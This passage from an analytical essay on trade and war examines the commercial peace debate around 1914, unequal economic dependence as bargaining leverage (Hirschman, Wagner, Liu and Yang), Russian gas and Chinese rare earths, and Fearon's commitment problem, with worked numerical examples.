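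The pattern continued after August 1914. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all traded heavily, stayed neutral. Most of the European states that joined later, such as Bulgaria, Romania and the Ottoman Empire, had traded much less. Denmark stayed neutral despite an unresolved territorial dispute with Germany. But small states have other reasons to avoid a war between great powers, and neutrals could sell to both sides. Belgium also traded heavily, but Germany invaded it.

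Gartzke and Lupu's account is weakest on Germany and Russia, which traded more with each other than any other pair in their data and whose entry turned a local war into a European one. Gartzke and Lupu place Russia in both groups, which is a fair description but makes it easier to fit Russian behaviour to the theory afterwards. Alliances do not fully resolve the problem either. Germany gave Austria-Hungary unconditional support in July 1914 after withholding it in 1912, which looks as much like a choice by the German government as a loss of control over its policy.

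The two groups of states also differed in more than trade. Many of the western crises concerned distant colonies, whereas Austria-Hungary saw Serbian nationalism as a threat to its survival as a great power. Governments may find it easier to compromise over distant territory than over their own survival, however much they trade. Even the Agadir crisis ended peacefully for several reasons. Besides the financial panic, the German navy was too weak to take on a France backed by Britain. Gartzke and Lupu accept that they cannot prove that interdependence "worked" in these crises, because they do not trace how concern about trade affected the decisions. They establish a correlation in a small number of cases, which makes 1914 look much less damaging to the theory than critics have supposed.

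### Tariffs and the people who gained from them

Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney, two other defenders of the commercial peace, argued in 2007 that researchers should look at how far governments restrict trade, rather than how much countries trade, which is what most studies count. Railways and steamships made transport much cheaper after the 1860s, so trade grew even where governments did nothing to open their markets. A country might then trade a great deal while its government still depended on the support of people who disliked foreign competition.

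High tariffs matter for the argument that merchants and exporters press their governments to keep the peace, because they shelter producers who could not survive open competition and who have little to lose if war disrupts trade. Prussian landowners are the standard example. They relied on subsidies to export grain to western Russia, and they backed an aggressive line against Russia when the two countries' newspapers attacked each other in the months before the war. Tariffs also brought in revenue, much of it from people who spent most of their income on food and other goods. Without tariffs, a government would have had to raise more from income and property taxes, which would have meant asking wealthier citizens to pay for its army.

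McDonald and Sweeney studied up to 32 states between 1865 and 1914 and found that those with lower barriers to trade took part in fewer militarised disputes. They also note that tariffs between Germany and Russia rose before the war, which helps explain why those two countries fought. Gartzke and Lupu find that pair the hardest to explain.

Tariffs may be a symptom of hostility rather than a cause of it. Governments that expect to fight have reason to protect their farms and steelworks, and those that already dislike each other are more likely to start a tariff war. Gartzke and Lupu make this criticism, arguing that protection seems closely tied to the forces pushing states towards war. McDonald and Sweeney's result is probably evidence about who held power in these countries, but it is weaker evidence that lower tariffs would have kept them at peace.

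The simpler point that commercial groups opposed the war has better support. Gartzke and Lupu cite several historians, including Joachim Remak, who wrote that businessmen on all sides were among the strongest advocates of peace in 1914, and Niall Ferguson, who found scarcely any evidence that their interests made them want a major European war. Trade seems to have created groups with an interest in peace, which is consistent with the theory, but those groups did not have enough influence over the emperors, ministers and generals who made the decisions.

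### Globalisation as a cause of the war

In *The Tragedy of Liberalism* (2005), the political scientist David Rowe accepts that economic integration restrains the use of force, but argues that this restraint helped to cause the First World War.

In a passage quoted in First Things' *Globalization and peace*, Rowe says liberals expect integration to create new classes with an interest in peace, to spread values that limit a state's ability to raise military force, and to give these values more political weight. He objects that a state less able to fight is not necessarily safer, because it may fail to deter a rival or to convince an ally that help will come.

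His argument uses the standard Heckscher–Ohlin theory, in which trade benefits the owners of whatever a country has in abundance and hurts the owners of whatever is scarce. Western Europe had many workers and relatively little land, so cheap grain from overseas tended to raise real wages and lower landowners' rents. Higher wages make it harder to recruit soldiers, because the state must either pay them more or conscript them and face their resentment. Landowners, who supplied many of Europe's officers, lost income and political influence. If this weakened the armies of states that wanted to keep the existing order, it would have made challenging that order more tempting.

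The argument holds only if trade weakened some armies more than others, since an equal effect on all of them would have left the military balance unchanged. It also has to be consistent with the land arms race just before the war, when Germany, France and Russia all enlarged their armies. If trade was making soldiers more expensive, governments were evidently willing to pay the higher price. Rowe still has a point that restraint on one side can invite an attack from the other, which is close to Morrow's objection.

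### German fear of Russia

Another explanation has more to do with the expected balance of power than with trade in 1914. Russia had a far larger population than Germany, and its economy was growing fast. The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI* summarises the historian Adam Tooze's account, in which Germans across the political spectrum grew terrified of Russia's growth and its alliance with France. Many concluded that they had to strike first or induce their rival to start a war before Russia was ready. German generals expected Russia's new army programme to be complete by about 1917.

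*Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, published by Schools History, makes a related claim about money. Ferguson thinks the decisive factor was that German military and civilian leaders were convinced their country could not win the arms race against its neighbours. On either account, the German government might have preferred war in 1914 to a worse position a few years later, even though it valued its trade with Russia.

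Trade and investment may have made this fear worse. French loans helped pay for Russian railways, which would carry grain to the ports and troops to the German border. German purchases of Russian goods also added to the growth that German generals feared.

Gartzke and Lupu object that Germany was itself a rising power, but a country can gain on Britain and France while falling behind Russia, so this isn't a strong objection. Fear of Russia's growth can explain why a war seemed acceptable to German leaders in 1914, but it doesn't explain why war came that summer. They already had this fear in 1912 and 1913, and both times they declined to give Austria-Hungary full support.

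Historians also disagree about how far German leaders wanted the war. Gartzke and Lupu mostly treat German policy as a bluff that failed, but they cite Keir Lieber, who reads newer evidence as showing that German leaders saw a good opportunity to start the war they wanted. If Lieber is right, the war is harder to explain as a contest of nerve that governments were caught up in, and trade looks like a weaker restraint.

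### Britain's plan to use trade as a weapon

The naval historian Nicholas Lambert argued in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that British officials had spent years before the war preparing to attack Germany through its dependence on world trade. British firms owned much of the world's merchant fleet, insured much of its cargo, financed much of its trade and ran many of its telegraph cables. The officials hoped that the German economy might collapse within months if Britain denied Germany these services at the start of a war.

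If Lambert is right, interdependence gave Britain a reason to think a war with Germany would be manageable. A government that expects its enemy to lose far more from a break in trade may see the break as an advantage. In *When Globalization Fails*, reviewed in Crisis Group's *Does Globalization Cause War?* (2015), James Macdonald argues more generally that great powers that depend on each other also feel insecure, and that this insecurity makes the international system unstable.

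The plan did not work as intended. In Lambert's account, the government tried it in August 1914 and gave most of it up within months, partly because it hurt British traders and angered the United States. Britain fell back on a slower naval blockade. Other naval historians doubt that the government ever adopted economic warfare as its main strategy. Plans for how to fight are also weak evidence about why a war began. Britain was the last of the five great powers to enter, after Germany had already chosen to fight France and Russia.

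### What the war cost in trade

The opportunity-cost argument assumes that war destroys the gains from trade. Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, tested this with a new dataset on trade during the First World War. They found that states made up for much of the trade they lost with enemies by trading more with allies and neutrals. These replacements were second best, so there was some loss, but it was small compared with the war's other damage.

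This fits the definition of dependence as what a party loses after finding the best replacement. Germany's trade with Britain, France and Russia was worth about 12 per cent of its output before the war. If Germany could have shifted all of this trade to other partners at prices 20 per cent worse (a figure invented for illustration), it would have lost about 2.5 per cent of output. A country can therefore trade heavily with others and lose only modestly when that trade ends. A government that expected a loss of about this size would not have seen it as a decisive reason to stay at peace.

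Some prewar planning did consider how to replace lost trade. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, kept the Netherlands out of his invasion route partly because he wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could go on trading. Some trade may continue even between enemies. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that governments have less reason to stop trade in goods whose benefits take longer to turn into military power.

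Glick and Taylor's *Collateral Damage*, which Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite, seems to contradict Gowa and Hicks. Using data going back to 1870, Glick and Taylor find that wars have large and lasting effects on trade and national income. They suggest that the losses from reduced trade may be at least as large as the direct losses from war, such as deaths.

The two studies partly measure different things. Glick and Taylor include losses to neutral countries and losses that continue long after the fighting ends. Neither kind of loss would have mattered much to a government in July 1914 that was thinking about its own position in a short war. Gowa and Hicks's measure therefore seems more relevant to what could have deterred these governments. But a belligerent's access to other trading partners depends partly on its enemies. Britain's blockade gradually closed off many of Germany's alternatives,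 and by the later years of the war Germans were short of food. A German government that looked only at the neutral ports open to it in 1914 would have underestimated its losses.

Judging by the volume of trade with future enemies would have led leaders to overestimate what they would lose when that trade stopped, but there is little sign that the governments of 1914 made this mistake. Gartzke and Lupu report that the political scientist Richard Rosecrance thinks leaders misjudged the value of interdependence and the losses war would bring. The Conversation's *Four things we get wrong about World War I* disputes the familiar view that leaders stumbled into war by mistake, and argues that they acted with foresight and had considered many of the consequences. On either view, the trade they stood to lose was a small part of their eventual losses, and the prospect of losing it was not enough to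 stop them.

Gowa and Hicks conclude that trade deters less when a belligerent can reach other markets. They take this as a reason to think the war was no great exception to the theory, since the trade at risk was easier to replace than it looked. This defence is reasonable, but if the trade of 1913 created too little dependence to restrain the great powers, we can't infer much about the safety of any two countries from high trade figures today. We would also need to know how easily each could replace its trade with the other.

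### What 1914 refutes

The war shows that a high level of trade is not enough to guarantee peace. Kant's remark that the spirit of trade cannot coexist with war is false if he meant it literally, whatever role the alliances played in 1914.

A single war does not disprove the weaker claim that trade lowers the risk of war. Suppose that a group of rival states would have had a 3 per cent chance of a general war each year without trade, and that trade cut this by a third, to 2 per cent. Over the 43 years from 1871 to 1914, the chance of at least one such war would have fallen from 73 per cent to 58 per cent, a large reduction that would still have left war more likely than not.

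By the same arithmetic, the long peace before 1914 is only slight evidence for the theory. With these figures, 43 years without a general war would have a 42 per cent chance of happening with trade and a 27 per cent chance without it.

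## How unequal dependence becomes power

A government can exploit a partner's need for trade without going to war. It can threaten to stop trading, and a partner with much more to lose may give something up to keep the trade going. The commercial peace argument explains little about such bargains, because nobody fights and the trade continues. But these bargains affect what the more dependent side has to accept during peacetime.

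### Hirschman on German trade in the 1930s

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade adds to a country's power in two ways. The supply effect is that a country can import goods that make it stronger in war, such as oil and metals. The influence effect is that its partners come to need its trade, so it can threaten to stop trading with them. Every sovereign government can make this threat to some degree because it controls its own borders.

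Baldwin (1980) points out in *Interdependence and power* that Hirschman treated the gain from trade and dependence on trade as two aspects of the same thing. The more a partner gains from the trade, the more a threat to end it can hurt.

A government that wants influence should therefore give its partners large gains that they can't easily get elsewhere, while keeping its own losses small if trade stops. Trading with small countries largely creates this imbalance by itself. In 1938, by Hirschman's figures, Germany bought 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 per cent of its imports, while Bulgaria supplied 1.5 per cent of Germany's imports and bought 1.1 per cent of its exports. Greece, Hungary, Turkey and Yugoslavia each sold roughly 40 per cent of their exports to Germany (including Austria, which Germany annexed that year), and Romania sold about a quarter.

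Germany also paid more than world prices for many of these goods, so farmers in the region had no other buyer as good. Wagner (1988) points out in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* that Hirschman denied such subsidies were necessary for Germany's influence, although some readers have concluded that Germany bought it. Hirschman thought the pattern began before Hitler, when Germany was a debtor with a weak currency and turned to countries in the same position. On his index of how far a country's trade favours small partners, German exports already scored 158 in 1925, against 114 for Britain and 93 for France. He worried that ordinary trade between large and small countries creates this kind of power even if nobody plans it.

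Germany's gains from this trade are harder to identify. Bulgaria joined the Axis in March 1941 and let German troops in. Greece and Yugoslavia, which had sold almost as large a share of their exports to Germany, resisted, and Germany invaded both the following month. Turkey stayed out of the war until 1945, when it declared war on Germany. Countries with similar trade shares made very different choices, and by 1941 the German army probably mattered more to them than German orders for tobacco and wheat. Wagner notes that Hirschman himself later gave reasons to doubt that the influence effect was as important as his book had implied.

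### Why only vulnerability gives lasting leverage

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity from its vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm a disruption does before the country adjusts to it, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has adjusted, for example by finding new suppliers or using less.

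Suppose a country buys all its fertiliser from one neighbour. If the neighbour stops selling, the country loses 10 a month for six months while it looks for other suppliers, and 1 a month from then on because the new fertiliser costs more. The neighbour offers to keep selling in return for a concession that costs the country 3 a month. Over the first six months, conceding costs 18 and refusing costs 60. After that, conceding still costs 3 a month but refusing costs 1, so refusing is cheaper overall after 27 months.

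The neighbour can therefore demand a lot from a government that is thinking about the next winter or election, and much less from one that is planning for a decade. If the neighbour carries out the threat, it also loses most of its leverage once the country finds other suppliers, because another stoppage would then do little harm.

Baldwin thinks that only vulnerability should be called dependence. He uses "sensitivity" more broadly than in the fertiliser example, for any case in which events in one country affect another. He writes that the price of caviar in the United States may follow prices abroad, but nobody would say that America depends on caviar.

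How strongly trade responds to events abroad and how much buyers would lose if it stopped can move in opposite directions, a point Baldwin takes from the economist Richard Cooper. If buyers have a good substitute at home, they may switch to it whenever foreign prices rise slightly, so trade responds strongly to events abroad. But because they have that substitute, they would lose little if the trade stopped.

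### Unequal gains in the bargaining model

The earlier dispute over a prize worth 100 shows how unequal dependence affects a settlement. War was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and peace with equal trade brought each side another 15. Now suppose the trade is worth 2 to A and 30 to B. A accepts any share of the prize from 48, and B would concede up to 100, the whole prize, to avoid a war that ended the trade. If the two sides settle at the midpoint of the range, the results are as follows:

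| Value of trade | A accepts from | B concedes up to | A's share at the midpoint | B's share | B's share plus trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 15 to each | 35 | 85 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 to A, 30 to B | 48 | 100 | 74 | 26 | 56 |

The range is 52 wide with unequal trade, compared with 20 without trade, so there is more room for a peaceful settlement. But B keeps 26 of the prize instead of 40. Unequal dependence can therefore preserve peace, or even make it safer, while worsening the weaker side's terms.

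B is still better off than it would be without trade, because the 30 it gains from trade is more than the 14 it gives up. This result assumes that the two sides split the difference. If A can instead make a single offer that B must accept or fight over, A can take the whole prize. B is then left with its 30 from trade, which is what it would expect from war. With equal trade, the same kind of offer would leave B with 15 of the prize and 15 from trade, also a total of 30. When A can dictate terms, B is therefore no better off than it would be without trade, however valuable the trade is.

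A can get some of this without threatening war, by threatening to stop trading. A would then lose 2 and B would lose 30. If the two sides divide the total gain of 32 equally, each ends up with 16, so B has to hand over 14. B lost the same amount in the dispute over the prize. In both cases, B gives up half the difference between what each side would lose if trade stopped.

### Wagner's objection

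Wagner accepts that the side that needs trade less can get a better economic deal, but he denies that this gives it political influence. In the example, B can hand over its 14 in money, perhaps by accepting a lower price for its exports. Suppose it has done so, and each side now gains 16 from the trade. A then asks B for a political concession, such as its vote at the United Nations.

If B would lose 5 by giving A the vote and A would gain only 2, no price suits both. A could threaten to end the trade, but it has already used that threat to get the best terms it could, so to get the vote as well it would have to return some of the money. If A would gain 10 from the vote, they can agree on any price between 5 and 10. At 7.5, they each end up with 18.5.

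If the dependence is reversed, so that A gains 30 from the trade and B gains 2, A pays B 14 and each again has 16. The vote worth 2 to A is still not sold, and the vote worth 10 still is. A concession is made only when the side that receives it gains more than the side that makes it loses. Wagner concludes that neither the size nor the direction of the inequality affects this. The argument assumes only that the two sides never settle for one deal when both would prefer another, so it does not depend on the midpoint rule.

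Some real bargains look like this. In April 2010, Ukraine extended Russia's lease on the naval base at Sevastopol by 25 years, to 2042, and Russia cut the price of Ukraine's gas by up to $100 per thousand cubic metres. Russia evidently valued the base more than the discount it had to give in return. But Russia had also set the original price, and it had cut off Ukraine's gas in 2006 and 2009. The more a supplier can charge to begin with, the less it really gives up by offering a discount. Dependence can therefore affect how much the weaker side gets for a concession, even where Wagner is right about whether the deal happens.

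Wagner's result also requires that A has already taken its advantage in money, which governments often do not do because private firms set most prices and trade agreements limit tariffs. Suppose A still gets 2 from the trade and B gets 30. A threatens to end the trade unless B makes the concession that costs B 5 and is worth 2 to A. B would rather lose 5 than 30. Wagner can reply that a payment of 3.5 would suit both sides better than the concession, and it would, but a government may find it very hard to tell its voters that it is paying tribute to another country. It can present a changed vote at the United Nations as its own decision.

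If B can't pay in money, it makes the concession because it depends more on the trade than the other side does. If the gains were reversed, B would lose only 2 from a break and would refuse to give up 5. Wagner's argument is therefore best read as a limit on Hirschman's. Unequal dependence gives political influence when the stronger side has leverage it has not already turned into better prices. Wagner adds in a footnote that a large state which sets its tariffs to get the most out of trade loses any chance of using that trade for political influence.

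Wagner adds other qualifications that apply whatever form the payment takes. A party that needs the trade less may also be more impatient, and an impatient bargainer gets worse terms. The weaker side may find another buyer or ally among other countries, and he expects this to reduce the effect of unequal dependence further.

### Measuring leverage from imports

Governments seem to act as if unequal dependence matters. The best statistical evidence comes from *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025), a working paper that measures how much leverage each country has over each of its trading partners. In their model, a dispute gives either government the chance to open negotiations, at some loss to itself, by threatening to withhold exports. The other can threaten the same in return. They then agree that the country with more to lose will make economic or political concessions worth half the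 difference between the two losses, as in the example above. Neither side carries out its threat, because both know in advance what they would lose.

Their measure of country $i$'s power over country $n$ is

$$\text{Power}_{i \to n} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\theta_k}\left(s^k_{ni} - s^k_{in}\right)$$

Here $s^k_{ni}$ is the share of $n$'s total imports that consists of goods of type $k$ from country $i$, and $s^k_{in}$ is the corresponding share of $i$'s total imports that comes from $n$. The trade elasticity $\theta_k$ measures how readily buyers of those goods switch suppliers when prices change. Dividing by $\theta_k$ gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace.

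Suppose that 4 per cent of $n$'s imports are machine parts from $i$, with an elasticity of 2, and 8 per cent of $i$'s imports are clothes from $n$, with an elasticity of 8. The machine parts contribute 2 to $n$'s dependence, and the clothes contribute 1 to $i$'s. Country $i$ therefore has more power over $n$ than $n$ has over $i$, although $i$ buys twice as large a share of its imports from $n$. In the data, Liu and Yang find that Taiwan has power over many larger economies because it dominates semiconductor production.

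Liu and Yang compared this measure with 19 million diplomatic events between 2001 and 2021, from expressions of interest in talks to military threats. When a country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, the two governments had 38.4 per cent more of these contacts in the following year, or 18.8 per cent more at the median. To check that diplomacy was not driving trade, they predicted changes in power from what each country imported before 2000 and what its suppliers later sold to the rest of the world. The relationship held, and it was stronger for goods with few substitutes, as we would expect if governments were responding to the damage a break in trade could do.

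This counts somewhat against Wagner, who gives no reason why greater inequality should lead to more negotiation. But it doesn't show that the weaker side gives way. Liu and Yang say they cannot assess the outcomes of these contacts, since they don't know what would have happened without them. More talks might produce concessions, or there might be more talks only because there are more quarrels.

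Their second finding is that governments reduce their dependence on a country when relations with it worsen. They looked at close elections, where a change of government in one country altered its relations with others for reasons those others did not control. When relations worsened by one standard deviation, the other country's power over the one that held the election rose from the median to the 85th percentile, mostly because the other country bought less from it. Governments were giving up some of the benefits of trade to be less exposed, which suggests they saw exposure as a political risk.

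In a model by Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu, described in ESSEC Business School's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, a country that would suffer badly from a break in trade cannot credibly promise to resist an attack on disputed territory. Reducing its dependence beforehand makes the promise more believable, but brings a loss in peacetime. This works only when the two economies are moderately connected, because war would disrupt little trade if there were little to begin with, and cutting ties would do too much economic harm if there were a great deal. If the attacker is unsure how much the defender values the territory, a less determined defender may also cut trade to appear tough, which makes the signal unreliable.

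### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a country's leverage often comes from its position in a network, which figures for trade between pairs of countries may not show. In many networks, most traffic passes through a few central points. A government with legal authority over such a point can watch what others do there, or shut them out.

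The main example is SWIFT, a company in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. Under pressure from the United States, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks in March 2012. Iran could not easily build a replacement, because a messaging system is useful only if other banks use it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half between 2011 and 2013, although a European ban on Iranian oil accounts for part of the fall.

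A chokepoint here means an input that is controlled by one supplier or coalition of suppliers and can't be obtained elsewhere. The supply of advanced computer chips contains several. A chokepoint may be a tiny part of a country's trade. In 2024 the United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals, according to the US Geological Survey, but car factories and missile makers could not work without them.

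A supplier in this position has an unusual advantage if it loses little by withholding the input. Liu and Yang assume that this is generally true of exporters. In their basic model, firms hire workers only after a dispute is over, so a government that blocks exports loses nothing. Its losses are relatively small even when firms have invested beforehand. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on the product, and it proved wrong for Russian gas.

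### Russian gas and Europe

In 2021 the European Union imported about 155 billion cubic metres of gas from Russia. The International Energy Agency put this at around 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports and close to 40 per cent of its consumption. Most of it came by pipeline, and Europe had too few terminals in the right places to replace it quickly with liquefied gas brought by ship.

Gazprom, the Russian state company that controlled the pipeline exports, reduced its gas supply to Europe before the invasion of Ukraine. According to the agency, it sent about a quarter less in the last three months of 2021 than a year earlier, even though prices were at record levels. It also left the storage sites it ran in Europe unusually empty.

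Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The EU imposed heavy sanctions but kept buying Russian gas. At the end of March, Vladimir Putin demanded payment in roubles, and on 27 April Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused. Within weeks it also cut off Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark. In June Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity, and in July to 20 per cent. It stopped the flow at the start of September, and explosions wrecked the pipeline later that month.

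Europe made some small concessions. Several large buyers opened rouble accounts at a Russian bank, and in July 2022 Canada, at Germany's request, waived its sanctions to return a repaired turbine that Gazprom said it needed. But the EU did not yield on the main issue, and it added sanctions and increased its aid to Ukraine. Hungary, which kept buying Russian gas, repeatedly delayed sanctions, but its government had been friendly to Moscow for other reasons too, so dependence on gas may explain only part of its behaviour.

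Europe's adjustment was expensive. The benchmark gas price rose from under 20 euros per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than 300 in late August 2022. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, estimated that by early 2023 EU governments had set aside about 650 billion euros, or about 4 per cent of a year's output, to protect households and firms from energy costs. This total gives an idea of how much pressure governments were under, but it doesn't directly measure the economic loss, since much of the money went from taxpayers to consumers and some went unspent.

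The cost also fell faster than many people expected. Russian pipeline deliveries to the EU dropped by about 80 billion cubic metres in 2022. European buyers replaced much of this with liquefied gas, especially from the United States, and cut their total gas use by 13 per cent. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December 2022, less than a year after deciding to build it. A mild winter helped, and by March 2023 the price was below 50 euros.

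Some German industrialists had warned of economic collapse if Russian gas stopped. Economists including Rüdiger Bachmann and Moritz Schularick had estimated in March 2022 that losing all Russian energy at once would cut German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent, which was much closer to what happened. Europe's sensitivity was very high and its vulnerability moderate, although gas prices settled at roughly twice their former level, which has continued to hurt energy-intensive industry.

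Bulgaria was a harder test, because it had bought around 90 per cent of its gas from Russia. It found other supplies within weeks, at first American liquefied gas and later gas piped through a new link from Greece. EU membership made this much easier. In 1938 Bulgaria had no comparable group of partners to turn to.

The cut also did lasting damage to Gazprom. High prices protected Russia at first, and its government earned more from oil and gas in 2022 than in 2021. But the western Siberian fields that supplied Europe had no pipeline to China, and Gazprom could not send most of their gas anywhere else. In 2023 it lost 629 billion roubles, its first annual loss in more than twenty years. The loss was far larger than Liu and Yang's model would suggest, because Gazprom had sunk so much money into pipelines that led to one set of customers.

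Russia lost most of its gas leverage over Europe by using it. Its share of EU gas imports fell from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 13 per cent in 2025, and in January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining imports by late 2027. Europe is still dependent to some degree, since the United States supplied more than half of the EU's liquefied gas in 2025.

The timing may also have weakened Russia's position. Its leverage was greatest before the invasion, when it could have offered to keep supplying gas in return for European restraint. By the time it made its largest cuts, European governments were already looking for other suppliers and had little reason to think a concession would secure their supply for long.

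### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals. A few of them, such as dysprosium and terbium, go into magnets that keep their strength at high temperatures. Manufacturers need these magnets for electric cars, jet engines and guided missiles. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the strongest type of permanent magnet.

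Japan was the first country to face the threat of a cut-off. In September 2010 it detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Liu and Yang describe how China then halted exports of critical minerals to Japan. China controlled 97 per cent of world production at the time, and Japan bought about 87 per cent of its supply from China. Japan released the captain after about two weeks. This looks like a success for China, although some researchers who examined the trade records doubt that China deliberately imposed an embargo.

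Japan then lent money to the Australian mining company Lynas, stockpiled rare earths and found ways to use less of them. It reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports to about 60 per cent over the following decade. Other countries did less. Prices soared in 2011 and then collapsed, and Molycorp, the only large American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. Private firms had little reason to keep an expensive alternative running when Chinese supplies were cheap again, so China kept most of its leverage.

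China used unequal dependence against the United States in 2025. On 4 April, two days after Donald Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By mid-April, the United States was charging tariffs of 145 per cent on Chinese goods, and China was charging 125 per cent on American ones. Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, roughly a quarter of the level a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan.

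On 12 May the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent for 90 days. American officials soon complained that China was issuing licences too slowly, and the United States restricted sales of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. After talks in London in June, China sped up the licences and the United States lifted those restrictions. In July it also allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the agreement on magnets.

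Governments had long treated restrictions on advanced chips as a national security issue and kept them out of trade talks, so the H20 decision was a notable concession. It also resembles the kind of exchange Wagner describes, in which each side gives up something the other values more. But the United States might not have made the concession if factories had not been running out of magnets.

China went much further on 9 October. It added five more rare earths to the list and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. After he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over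 fentanyl and suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The United States conceded more than it had intended when it raised tariffs in April. Rare earths were probably an important reason, but not the only one. The tariffs were also raising costs for American firms, and the fall in share and bond prices in April had already led Trump to suspend tariffs on most other countries. Each side had discovered that the other could cut off something it needed, and China made concessions too. American tariffs on Chinese goods remained far above their level at the start of the year.

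In *The old IPE and the new*, Keohane (2009) admitted that his and Nye's theories of unequal interdependence assumed a hierarchy of rich countries over poor ones. China's leverage in rare earths does not fit that assumption. China has much lower income per head than the United States, and it gained this leverage by dominating an industry that richer countries had given up.

The American government is now paying to reduce its dependence. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material, nearly twice the Chinese price at the time. The guarantee should protect the company from a price collapse like the one that ruined Molycorp. But a large new magnet factory under the same agreement was not due to open until 2028, and the heaviest rare earths will probably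 take longer to replace. America has to build much of the industry it needs, whereas Europe's gas importers could use existing ships and gas fields.

China has also been more careful than Russia was. It used licences, which officials can grant or delay, and restored most shipments once talks made progress. By August 2025 its magnet exports were higher than a year earlier. This let China keep its customers while reminding them that it could stop supplying them. The sales it risked were small, so it could wait. But every large buyer now has a reason to pay for alternatives, and China's leverage will probably decline as these come into use.

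A second dispute with Japan suggests that this power still has limits. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China demanded that she withdraw the remark, and she refused. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they might strengthen the Japanese armed forces, a category that can include rare earths. Japan was less dependent on China for rare earths than it had been in 2010, and China was demanding much more than it had then, when it wanted a fishing captain released.

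## What happens while one side's dependence is falling

Dependence rarely ends all at once. Japan spent a decade reducing its need for Chinese rare earths, and Europe is taking several years to give up Russian gas. During that time, both sides can see that one will soon be in a stronger position, and the other has to decide whether to wait for that to happen.

### A promise the rising side cannot keep

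Fearon's second main explanation for war, after private information, is that a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. A two-period example shows how this commitment problem can lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off than a deal would.

Suppose two sides have 100 to divide in each of two periods. War costs each side 20, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If they fight in the first period, the declining side wins with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. By the second period, its chance of winning falls to 0.3, so a war then would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to it.

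If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole 100 now and 10 in the second period, when the rising side will offer just enough to stop it fighting. Waiting therefore brings at most 110, so it fights now. War leaves the two sides with a total of 160, instead of the 200 they would have had in peace.

Many deals would suit both sides better than war. The rising side expects only 20 from a war now, so it would give up the whole first period and promise the other side 50 in the second. The declining side would then have 150 and the rising side 50. But in the second period, the rising side would do better to offer 10 and keep 90, and nobody could hold it to its promise. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about states. Both would like a guarantee that the rising one will not exploit its position, but both know it would later be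 worthless.

The result reverses if the decline is smaller. If the declining side's later chance of winning exceeds 0.6, a war in the second period is worth more than 40 to it. The rising side must then offer it more than 40, so the declining side gets more than 140 by waiting.

The example follows Fearon in letting the rising side dictate the later terms. If the declining side could dictate them, it would offer the rising side only what that side could expect from a war, and keep the rest. The table shows the most that the declining side can get in each case:

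| Declining side's later chance of winning | Waiting, if the rising side sets the later terms | Waiting, if the declining side sets them | Fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 150 | 190 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 180 | 140 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 150 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 130 | 140 |

If the declining side's later chance of winning is 0.3, it can get anywhere from 10 to 50 in the second period, but it will wait only if it gets at least 40. The midpoint of that range would give it 30, so it would still fight. If its chance will fall below 0.2, it fights now no matter who sets the later terms.

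Trade helps less here than it did in a single dispute. Suppose peace also brings each side trade worth 10 a period. The declining side keeps its 10 in the first period, but in the second the rising side can take that 10 by offering a smaller share. With trade, waiting brings 120, which is still less than 140.

Under the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), war follows if power is about to shift by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose, in Powell's model of a lasting rivalry, that governments care about the future almost as much as the present. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits in dispute, the declining side attacks when its chance of victory is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough to make it attack.

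Ordinary economic growth seldom shifts power that quickly. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts come from deliberate investments in arms, especially nuclear weapons. A government has good reason not to start a weapons programme if a rival can see it and threaten to attack. They attribute preventive wars to uncertainty about whether a programme exists, as in Iraq in 2003.

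### Why the declining side is tempted to strike first

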